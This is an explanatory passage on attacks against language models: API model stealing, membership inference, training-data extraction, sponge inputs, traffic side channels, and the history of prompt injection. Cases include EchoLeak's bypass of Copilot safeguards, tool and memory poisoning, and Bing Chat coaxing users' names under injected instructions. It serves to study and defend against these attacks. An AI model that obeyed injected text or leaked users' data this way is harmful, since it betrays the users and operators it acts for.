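*z* = *W* · *g*(prompt).

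The vocabulary is much larger than the width. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of Meta's LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited this difference in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If the width were 2 and the vocabulary 3, every output *z* would be a mixture of the same two columns of *W*, so all outputs would lie on one plane in three-dimensional space and at most two could be independent. For any width *h*, the number of independent outputs (the rank) stops growing at *h* as an attacker collects more. Rounding errors blur this limit, so the researchers calculated how far the outputs spread in each independent direction and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a known width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. The same calculation yields *W* itself, except for an unknown *h*-by-*h*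 matrix that mixes its columns.

No commercial API showed all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to chosen tokens, for example to suppress a word. Adding the same large bias to four tokens lifts them into the top five, beside the token that was already most likely. Subtracting that token's log-probability and the bias from a lifted token's log-probability gives the difference between their original logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary, four tokens at a time, reveals all the logits up to a shared constant.

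OpenAI permitted the attack on five of its models and confirmed each width:

| Model | Width found | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

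OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the last two widths. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta independently found the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000.

The last layer is a small part of a model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in its being stolen and no obvious way to reach the layer beneath. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) goes slightly further by showing that, in some designs, the shape of the outputs reveals a narrower bottleneck under the last layer. A competitor could learn something about the architecture from this, but would still be far from having a copy of the model.

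OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the disclosure, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that major models no longer accept the queries the attack relied on. Commercial services now typically return only the top 5 or 20 log-probabilities, according to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026). Restricting logit bias also affects honest developers, who use it to force answers into a fixed format. A milder rule forbids only using logit bias and log-probabilities together. This keeps both features usable, but it makes the attack only about ten times more expensive. Adding noise to the logits also hinders the attack but can make the answers worse.

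Providers can also monitor queries for signs of extraction. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that queries may look harmless individually but form a suspicious pattern together. To detect that pattern, a provider has to store and link queries, including across accounts if the attacker opens several, which puts other users' privacy at risk.

### Whose records were in the training data

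Many models are more confident about records they were trained on than about new ones. A membership inference attack uses this difference to find out whether a given record was in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues did this with "shadow models" in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains several models on data similar to the target's, if possible on the same commercial service. The attacker knows which records each shadow model was trained on, and can therefore train a classifier to tell those records from others by the probabilities the model returns. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target's output.

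One target model, trained on 10,000 records, sorted shoppers into 100 styles by which of 600 products they had bought. The researchers built 20 shadow models to attack it. Half of the records in the test were members of the training set, so guessing would have been right half the time. When the attack named a record as a member, it was right 94 per cent of the time on Google's service and 74 per cent on Amazon's (medians across the styles), and it missed hardly any members. On Texas hospital records, it was right about 66 per cent of the time when it named a member. Membership alone can be sensitive in medical data, because a patient whose record was used to train a model for one disease probably has that disease.

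The attack did no better than guessing against a model of census incomes that was equally accurate on its training records and new ones. The shopping model on Google's service had severely overfitted, getting 99.9 per cent of its training records right but only 65.6 per cent of new ones. Later work made the attack look more serious. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) reported that a simple threshold rule came close to the accuracy of shadow models, and *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) cites research from 2022 showing that shadow models substantially understate the leak.

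Shokri and colleagues tried several defences on a shopping model of their own:

| Defence | Model's accuracy on new records | Attack's accuracy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 92% |
| Round probabilities to one decimal place | 66% | 89% |
| Return only the label | 66% | 66% |
| Moderate penalty on large weights in training | 72% | 77% |
| Strong penalty | 63% | 53% |

The moderate penalty also helped honest users, since it reduced overfitting. On the hospital data, though, a penalty strong enough to stop the attack cut the model's accuracy from 55 to 35 per cent. Differential privacy instead adds randomness to training, which guarantees that the procedure would be almost equally likely to produce the same model with or without any one record. Strong guarantees usually reduce accuracy as well.

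### Text that a model can recite

Extraction attacks recover training text that the attacker has never seen, whereas membership inference only confirms that a record the attacker already holds was in the training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and looked for passages that were suspiciously predictable to the model. One test compared the model's score for a passage with how well an ordinary file compressor could shrink it. If the model easily predicts a random-looking string that the compressor can't shrink, the model has probably memorised it. Of 1,800 candidates, 604 were in the training data, and 16 of those contained private individuals' contact details.

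Models were more likely to memorise text that was repeated in their training data, and larger models memorised more. One training document contained many web addresses, some of them repeated. The largest GPT-2 reproduced every address that occurred at least 33 times, and the smallest reproduced none. The pattern has held for later models. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports that one measure of how much of *The Great Gatsby* could be extracted from Llama 2 rose from 1.2 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter version to 20.9 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter version.

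*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that ChatGPT could be made to reveal training data, although chat models had at first seemed safer. When the researchers asked it to continue random snippets, only 0.02 per cent of its output tokens belonged to copied passages. They then asked it to repeat a single word endlessly. After several hundred repetitions it sometimes began producing other text, and part of that text was training data. For $200 they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages, counting only matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of web text. Memorised personal information appeared in 16.9 per cent of the generations they checked for it. The trick worked on no other commercial model they tried. They told OpenAI about it 90 days before publishing.

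Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. Without a jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the first *Harry Potter* novel nearly word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8 per cent after a jailbreak that took 258 attempts. GPT-4.1 took 5,179 attempts and stopped after the first chapter. These figures come from the best runs, on models from 2025. Most experiments with the eleven copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less.

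Some larger claims are disputed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reports that models given extra training on novels can reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, when the usual minimum is about 37, and that the prompts contained summaries that might give away the book's phrases. Cooper accepts that some of the paper's long matches are genuine and that extra training can bring out memorised text. A control test on text from outside the training data helps to settle such cases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes models that reproduced such text just as often as text they were trained on, because they were copying it from the prompt.

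Removing duplicates from the training data has little effect on honest users, but it is a weak protection on its own. GPT-2's developers removed duplicate documents, but text repeated within a document remained. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a Pythia model trained on deduplicated data emitted memorised text about as often as the same model trained on the original data (0.596 against 0.548 per cent of tokens). Differential privacy lengthens training and is hard to apply to web text, where one person's details may appear on many pages. An output filter can block long copied passages, but it also blocks legitimate quotation.

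A shop that trains its assistant on past chats might put them into the model's weights, and *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) studies that danger. Removing names and addresses before training reduces it, though automatic removal will miss some. If the shop only retrieves old emails when it needs them, they don't enter the weights.

### Queries built to waste computing time

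Two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of computation. Some chips save computation by skipping zeros inside a network, so an attacker can look for inputs that produce few zeros. With text, rare character strings split into more tokens than common words, and a longer answer needs more runs of the model. In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "sponge examples" for inputs that exploit these differences. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), sponge examples raised energy use and delay roughly thirtyfold on language models whose internals the researchers knew. A single input to a commercial translation service raised its response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

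If each of an attacker's requests takes thirty times the normal computing time, the attacker can use half of the total by sending one request in 31. Limits on input length, answer length and time per request contain the damage, but they also cut off honest customers who paste in a long correspondence about a damaged delivery.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

Some attackers only need to watch network traffic, for instance from the same Wi-Fi. Encryption hides the words of a chat but not the size and timing of the data packets. Many services send each piece of an answer as soon as the model produces it, so a packet's size reveals the length of the tokens inside.

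In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained classifiers on these sizes and timings to pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. The classifiers identified the topic but did not recover the words. For most models they scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines how many such conversations they find with how rarely they raise a false alarm. *NetEcho* (2025) examines how an observer can estimate token lengths as a step towards recovering the conversation. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) covers 60,000 exchanges with ten models and finds that the traffic can also reveal which model is answering. Rewording the prompts weakened that leak but did not remove it. In systems where several agents cooperate, one agent's traffic alone gave clues about the task.

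An ordinary user can also learn about other people's prompts from response times. Some services store the results of processing a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so an unusually fast answer can show that somebody else recently sent similar text. Keeping a separate store for each customer prevents this, but the service must then process the same text again for each one.

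A service can pad its packets to a uniform size to hide their lengths from an observer on the network, but this uses more bandwidth and leaves the timing visible. It can also send several tokens together, which reveals only their combined length but makes the answer appear in bursts. Sending the whole answer at once, with padding, hides most of the pattern, but the user sees nothing until the model has finished.

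## Prompt injection is found and named, 2022 to 2023

Prompt injection can take a single ordinary sentence, unlike copying a model through its API, which takes many queries and some mathematics. The attack came to light in 2022, when companies were building products on GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020.

### The first examples

Preamble, an AI safety start-up, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and kept the report private until September. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company found the flaw while using GPT-3 to classify text, and OpenAI confirmed receipt of the report within half an hour. Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, says Jon Cefalu made the report.

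Most people learned of the problem from Riley Goodside, who posted examples on Twitter on 11 September. He asked GPT-3 to translate a sentence from English to French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore those directions and output a taunt, which GPT-3 did. Goodside then added a warning to the developer's part of the prompt that the text might contain trick directions and that the model must not follow them, but GPT-3 still output the taunt.

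A day later, Willison (2022) named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He considered it a security flaw because GPT-3's paying customers were building products by joining a fixed prompt to whatever a user typed. He also got the model to print the developer's prompt, which a start-up might regard as a trade secret.

People proposed fixes within days, and others broke them. Goodside put the user's text in quotation marks, using a strict format that programmers use for data. Brian Mastenbrook got past this by including a finished translation in his text, so that the model moved on to what looked like the next task. Another proposed fix was to ask a model afterwards whether an injection had taken place. Marco Buono got past this check with an input that also instructed the model not to report an injection.

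That same week, the job site Remoteli.io was running a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to reply cheerfully to tweets about remote work. Users got it to recite its instructions and say that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". Hundreds of people tried the trick before the bot shut down, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022). Willison told the magazine that the damage depends on who sees the output. If only the attacker sees it, the worst result is probably an embarrassing screenshot.

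Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, measured how often such attacks work. They took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and added short handwritten attacks. One kind of attack tried to make the model print a hostile sentence. The best version succeeded in 58.6 per cent of attempts on the newest GPT-3 model and 13.8 per cent on the smallest. The newest model was probably easier to hijack because it was better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Attacks that used harmless sentences succeeded more often, in 70 per cent of attempts.

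Perez and Ribeiro also tried to extract the developer's prompt. A plain request to print it worked in 2.9 per cent of attempts, but disguising the request as a spelling check raised the rate to 23.6 per cent. An attacker who can rephrase and retry therefore has a much better chance of success than 2.9 per cent.

The best-known leak of a prompt came a few months later. Microsoft presented Bing Chat, a search assistant built on an OpenAI model, on 7 February 2023. The next day, Stanford student Kevin Liu got it to write out its system prompt, as Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023) reported. Willison (2023) quoted rules from the extracted prompt that gave the assistant the secret name Sydney and told it to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". The Decoder's *Student hacks new Bing chatbot search aka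 "Sydney"* warned that the model might have invented the rules, but Microsoft confirmed that they were real, according to BGR.

### Why a model follows the wrong text

The first GPT-3 applications sent the model one block of text. Chat services now usually offer separate fields for the system prompt and the user's message, but their software joins the fields into one sequence of tokens, with a short marker before each part to show whether the developer or the user wrote it.

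The markers are tokens too, and they have an effect only because the model was trained on many conversations that contained them. This training made the model more likely to follow the system prompt, but it did not add a check that blocks instructions from elsewhere, so other text can reverse the effect. An operating system, by contrast, checks a user's permissions against a list before it opens a file, and the wording of the request can't change the result.

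Services can prevent outsiders from typing the real markers, for example by converting them to ordinary characters, but imitations may still work. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes attacks that add invented conversation turns to a message, so that the model treats the user's request as already answered and moves on to the attacker's. One version doesn't copy any particular model's marker format, which makes it harder for keyword filters to catch. The attacks worked on OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, a Chinese model.

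A developer can't have the model ignore every instruction outside the system prompt. A shop's assistant has to do what customers reasonably ask, and it has to apply the returns policy that the harness retrieves, which may include an instruction such as "ask for a photo". The model must use an instruction's source and content to judge whether to follow it. Companies later trained models to rank instructions by source, but this too is a learned tendency that an attacker can try to overcome.

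### SQL injection and the confused deputy

The usual fix for SQL injection is the parameterised query. To look up an order for a visitor, for example, a shop's program first sends the database a command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = ?`

The database works out the structure of this command and takes the visitor's text separately, as a value to compare with the order numbers. Even if the text is a complete SQL command, the database never runs it.

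In 2022, Willison hoped for a language model that would take instructions in one field and data in another. OpenAI already had an editing model with two such fields, but injections in the data field still worked on it. By April 2023, he thought that real separation was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the design of language models at the time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also changed its view. It had once suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In December 2025, the NCSC's David C warned that this comparison leads experienced security staff to expect a fix like the parameterised query, when there may never be one.

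He prefers the older idea of a confused deputy. In a textbook case, every employee at a company can run a program that has permission to write to the billing file. An employee without access to that file tells the program to save its output there. The program has permission, so it overwrites the billing records. Programmers can fix this by having the program use the employee's permissions, not its own, for any file the employee names.

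That repair depends on knowing whose request the program is carrying out. When a language model calls a refund tool, the call doesn't show whether the returns policy or a customer's fake notice led to it, because both were in the same sequence and both may have contributed. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to limit what a confused model can do. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

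David C also draws a warning from SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now adding language models to their products in the same way.

### The user becomes the victim

In 2022, attackers typed their injections themselves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection.

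The researchers tested Bing Chat, the code-suggestion tool GitHub Copilot, and mock assistants they built on GPT-4 and an earlier OpenAI model. Bing Chat could read the page open beside it in Microsoft's Edge browser. To test it, they put instructions in the hidden comments of web pages stored on their own computers, where the public could not come across them. The mock assistants could search, open web addresses, read and send email, look up contacts and save notes, but all the content was prepared in advance and nothing reached a real system.

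| Harm | What the assistant did | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of information | Coaxed users into giving their real names, to pass on to the attacker | Bing Chat and a mock assistant |
| Fraud | Told users that they had won a gift card and should verify their account | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Recommended harmful links | Bing Chat |
| Malware | Sent the injection on by email to the user's contacts | Mock assistant |
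| Intrusion | Fetched new orders from the attacker's server, or saved the injection in its notes and followed it again in a later session | Mock assistant |
| Manipulated answers | Gave false summaries, left out a newspaper, and denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize | Bing Chat |
| Loss of service | Worked on pointless background tasks until the request timed out | Bing Chat |

In one test, a researcher played a journalist who asked Bing Chat about the weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the journalist's work and whether they published under their real name. Once the researcher gave a name, the assistant offered a link to a "secret online community", with a code it said it had made from the name. The injected instructions were only to persuade the user without raising suspicion, and the assistant chose the topics and the flattery itself.

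An injection usually stayed active for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but it followed similar text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered what users typed but not what the assistant read. Copilot was harder to attack, and the injections worked much less well inside larger programs.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that the attacks were possible on a product in public use, but they did not measure how often the attacks would succeed. They also did not plant an injection on a public page and wait for a search to find it. Many of the attacks worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show how easy the attacks were to write. They informed OpenAI and Microsoft before publishing.

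The user becomes the victim because the attacker's text enters the user's session. The assistant can read the user's conversation, and perhaps their inbox, and it acts with their permissions. The user can't see the hidden comment and has no reason to distrust an answer that appears under Microsoft's name. A single page can affect everyone who asks an assistant about it. Once assistants gained more tools, attackers could steal data without persuading the user of anything.

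### A formal definition

By late 2023, researchers had many examples but no common way to compare them. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, supplied a definition. An application has a target task, which consists of an instruction *s*ᵗ and data *x*ᵗ. It joins the two and sends them to a model *f*, which returns

*f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x*ᵗ),

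where ⊕ means joining two texts. The attacker has another task in mind, with its own instruction *s*ᵉ and data *x*ᵉ, and can change only the application's data. An attack *A* builds altered data

*x̃* = *A*(*x*ᵗ, *s*ᵉ, *x*ᵉ),

and succeeds if *f*(*s*ᵗ ⊕ *x̃*) accomplishes the attacker's task instead of the target task. For example, a shop might ask a model whether a review is positive or negative, and a reviewer might add text that makes the model write an advertisement.

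Liu and colleagues sorted the known attacks by what they add to the data. They tested each on GPT-4, with the instruction in the system prompt and the data in the user's message. Seven ordinary tasks, such as spotting spam and summarising text, served as both target and injected tasks, which gave 49 combinations. They scored how well the model did the injected task from 0 to 1. For five of the tasks, the score is the share of correct answers.

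| Family of attack | What comes before the injected task | Average score on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Nothing | 0.62 |
| Escape characters | A line break or similar character | 0.66 |
| Context ignoring | A statement that the earlier instructions no longer count | 0.65 |
| Fake completion | An invented answer to the target task | 0.70 |
| Combined | All three additions | Above 0.70 |

The naive attack uses no trick, and it did nearly as well as the others, so the separate fields for system prompt and user gave little protection on this model. Across ten models, the combined attack scored 0.62. This understates how often the models followed the attacker, because a model can attempt the injected task and get it wrong. In the same tests, the models' answers matched, at a rate of 0.78, the answers they gave when asked to do the injected task directly. Larger models tended to be easier to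 attack, as Perez and Ribeiro also found.

The definition makes success easy to check, but it fits some attacks badly. Bing Chat answered the question about the weather before it started questioning the journalist, so it did the attacker's task in addition to the user's. This is more dangerous than replacing the user's task, because the user gets a normal answer and notices nothing.

### How well models separate instructions from data

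A model can confuse data with instructions even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that was told only to summarise an ordinary email. The email asked its reader to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

To measure this, they take an instruction *s*, some data *d* and an unrelated request *x*, which they call a probe. They put the probe first with the data and then with the instruction, and compare the model's outputs:

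separation = E [ *D*( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ].

Here *g* gives the probabilities of the model's possible outputs, *D* measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and E is the average over many examples. If the model joins its two inputs and produces the same outputs wherever the probe is placed, the separation is zero.

Nobody can calculate this exactly, because a model has too many possible outputs. Zverev and colleagues therefore use probes with a one-word answer that would hardly ever appear otherwise. In one test, the model must say whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the probe. The practical score is the share of probes that the model does not answer when they are in the data, out of those it answers when they are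 in the instruction.

Their test set has 9,160 examples. GPT-4 answered about 83 of every 100 probes when they were placed in the system prompt, and still answered about 66 of those 83 when they were in the user's message. Its separation score was 20.8 per cent. The table gives the scores of several models and, in brackets, the share of system-prompt probes each one answered, as a rough measure of usefulness.

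| Model | No defence | Best wording of the prompt | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% (83.3%) | 95.3% (96.6%) | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% (79.2%) | 89.5% (83.2%) | not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% (36.7%) | 92.4% (15.3%) | 95.0% (30.1%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% (86.0%) | 49.8% (74.0%) | 98.4% (51.6%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% (83.3%) | 62.6% (59.7%) | 93.3% (16.5%) |

More capable models were no better at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that small models often fail to do two things at once, while large ones carry out both the task and the probe. Extra training brought the separation scores close to 100 per cent, but the models then ignored many requests they should have carried out.

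GPT-4 improved most when the prompt explained which block contained the task and which the data. It still answered hundreds of probes that it should have ignored, even though it had generated much of the test set, which may have given it an advantage. The low scores without a defence are also hard to interpret, because models learn to do what users ask, and answering a question in the user's message is not always a mistake. The probes are harmless and contain no persuasion, so a score of 95 per cent is weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker who can try many wordings.

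Zverev and colleagues concluded that a real solution would probably require changing the design of the models. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a change. A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. When a token arrives as data, *ASIDE* rotates its usual embedding to produce a different one. Every token therefore carries a label, not just the marker at the start of a passage, and nothing an attacker types can remove it. The model still has to learn in training what the difference means, so it could still follow an instruction in the data.

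## Assistants gain tools and injected text starts to act, 2023 to 2026

In the first attacks of 2022, injected text could only change what a model wrote. Once a model has tools, an injected instruction can also make it read files, send emails, make purchases or delete data, within its permissions.

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collected 36 attacks on AI systems from February 2023 to January 2026. Most were demonstrations by security researchers, including these four:

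| Date | Target | Where the injected text was | What the target did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Email assistants | An email | Copied the text into outgoing emails, where other assistants read it and did the same |
| August 2024 | Slack AI, a workplace chat assistant | A message in a public channel | Leaked the contents of private channels |
| October 2024 | Claude, with control of a computer | A web page | Ran malicious software that connected to the attacker |
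| August 2025 | Google Assistant | A calendar invitation | Operated smart-home devices and streamed video of the user over Zoom |

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
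- a way to send information out.

Attackers can also get data out of an agent without an email tool. If the agent's answer can include an image from another website, the image's web address can contain stolen data, which the user's browser sends to the attacker's server when it requests the image. A link works too, if the user clicks it.

Willison listed 17 products in which researchers had found such a flaw between April 2023 and June 2025. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which data left the product. After such a fix, attackers could still fool the model but could not get the stolen data out.

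No maker can do this for people who combine tools from several sources themselves, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, encourages. Sometimes a single tool is enough for an attack. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, offers an MCP tool that reads problem reports that anyone can file on public projects. The same tool can open the user's private projects and propose changes to public ones. An instruction in a public report could make an agent copy private material into a proposed change, where the attacker could read it.

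The shop's assistant also meets all three conditions. It looks up orders that include names and home addresses, it reads reviews and emails from strangers, and it can send emails or show images in its replies. Suppose a review on a lamp's product page contains an instruction for any AI assistant to end its answers with an image from the attacker's website and to put the customer's home address in the image's URL. A customer asks why their lamp is late. The harness retrieves the product page, including the review, and the model looks up the order. If the model follows the instruction, the customer's browser requests the image and sends the home address to the attacker. The customer sees a normal answer with a small image below it.

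How much data the attacker gets depends on the lookup tool. If the harness releases only the logged-in customer's orders, each conversation can leak one customer's records. If the model can look up any order number, a single conversation may leak many customers' records. An attacker who uses the chat window directly doesn't need the picture, because they already receive the assistant's reply.

Willison's three conditions apply only to data theft. An attacker can get a false refund from an assistant that reads untrusted text and has a payment tool, even if the assistant has no access to private data and no way to send data out. Later designs that remove one of the three conditions may therefore still leave the shop's money exposed.

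### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that one email from outside the company could make Copilot leak this material. They named the attack EchoLeak, and it is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' account.

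The attacker sent an employee a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and staff training, and repeated the instructions in each section. Copilot searches for passages related to the employee's question, so covering many topics made Copilot more likely to find the email. The attacker didn't need an account with the company or access to Copilot.

When the employee asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and put them in the same prompt. The email contained instructions to include the most sensitive information from the prompt in the web address of an image. When the answer appeared, the employee's browser automatically requested the image and sent the information with the request. Anything in the prompt could leak, including earlier chat messages and the retrieved files. Ravia calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee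 didn't have to click on anything, although they did have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had four safeguards in place, and the researchers got past all of them:

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Keep emails with instructions for an AI away from the model | The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned an AI |
| Link filter | Remove outside links and images from Copilot's answers | It did not recognize one of the ways to write them |
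| List of approved websites | Stop the browser from loading images from anywhere else | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch pages from other sites on request |
| Source references | Show the user which documents an answer relied on | The email instructed its reader not to mention it |

The link filter and the list of approved sites had ordinary programming gaps that Microsoft could close. The classifier is harder to repair, because an attacker can always reword the email. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections for training such classifiers are scarce. His company sells a competing safeguard, so it has an interest in calling existing ones inadequate, but the demonstration supports him.

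Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published a notice on 11 June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that the filter had missed. Microsoft reportedly also added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. Excluding those messages makes Copilot safer but less useful, because employees often ask about emails from customers and suppliers.

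Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind in the sense that it worked on a real product, but Microsoft said that nobody had used it in an actual attack, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. After EchoLeak was fixed, Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* described another flaw that let outsiders obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had already fixed this flaw when it published the notice.

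### Poisoned tools, memories and code

An agent needs to know what each tool does, so the harness adds a short description of every tool to the prompt. The tool's supplier writes this description and can put an injection in it. Invariant Labs, a security company, drew attention to this attack, known as tool poisoning, in April 2025. If the shop used a free parcel-tracking tool, the supplier could use the description to instruct the model to send the whole conversation along with each parcel number. The supplier would then receive customers' conversations in requests that looked normal. Brodt and colleagues list a demonstration from the same month in which a malicious MCP server (a program that provides tools) obtained users' conversations.

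The shop could read the tool's description before installing it, but the supplier might change the description later. The description is also in the prompt even when the model doesn't use the tool, so a poisoned description of a tracking tool could affect a conversation about a refund.

Memory lets an injection outlast the conversation it arrived in. Some assistants save notes about a user and add them to every later prompt. In a September 2024 demonstration, a web page that ChatGPT read for its user got it to save the attacker's instructions as one of these notes. ChatGPT then kept leaking the user's data in later conversations. In October, another demonstration used a saved note to make ChatGPT repeatedly check a GitHub page for new instructions, which the attacker could change at any time. Greshake and colleagues had tried both ideas on a mock assistant in 2023.

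Once a poisoned note is saved, it is in every prompt, whatever the user asks, so starting a new chat doesn't help. The user has to find the note and delete it. A poisoned email can also stay in an inbox for months, but it takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it.

Coding agents are especially exposed because they read text from strangers, run commands and often work on computers that hold passwords and API keys. Seven of the 21 attacks that Brodt and colleagues list for 2025 and January 2026 were against coding agents. In August 2025, a demonstration showed that text in a project's code could make GitHub Copilot bypass its own controls and run an attacker's commands. The text could also be in a bug report or on a web page. Trail of Bits used a bug report to make Copilot add a backdoor that could pass human review to a software project. *AgentHopper*, a demonstration from December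 2025, spread from one project to another through the agents that worked on them.

An agent that reads the web can be attacked even if the project's own files have been checked. PromptArmor, another security company, hid an instruction in tiny type in an online guide. Google's coding tool Antigravity read the guide, collected passwords and code from the user's project, and sent them to the attacker through its built-in browser, according to Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

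### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

Some attacks on agents do not use injected text. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read pages and act in the user's accounts. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that another extension could start tasks in Claude for Chrome by forging a click (The Hacker News, 2026).

The flaw came from an incomplete repair. In April, the security firm LayerX had found that another extension could send Claude any instruction through the claude.ai website. Anthropic responded in May by limiting such requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. A click on a certain page element starts a task. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this. Any extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore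 create the element and use a script to click it.

By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. In a mode called "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in the other. Manifold had reported it on 21 May, and Anthropic closed the report, saying it was already tracking the underlying problem. The Hacker News confirmed that the flaw was still present in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), Anthropic's earlier repair changed what could be asked but not who could ask it.

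Manifold classified the attack as indirect prompt injection because it triggers a prompt. By the definition used here, it is an ordinary authorisation flaw, a failure to check who is giving a command. Anthropic wrote the nine prompts, the attacker can only choose among them, and Claude follows the chosen prompt without confusing data with instructions. The attack would work just as well on a model immune to prompt injection. It worked on all three Claude models Manifold tested, and the proposed fix is one line of code that rejects forged clicks.

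The label affects where a team looks for a solution. More training or a better injection filter would not stop a forged click. Anthropic took the extension out of beta in August 2026 with built-in defences against prompt injection, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026), but those defences address a different problem. An attacker could still combine the two kinds of attack by emailing someone an injection and then using a forged click to make Claude read the inbox.

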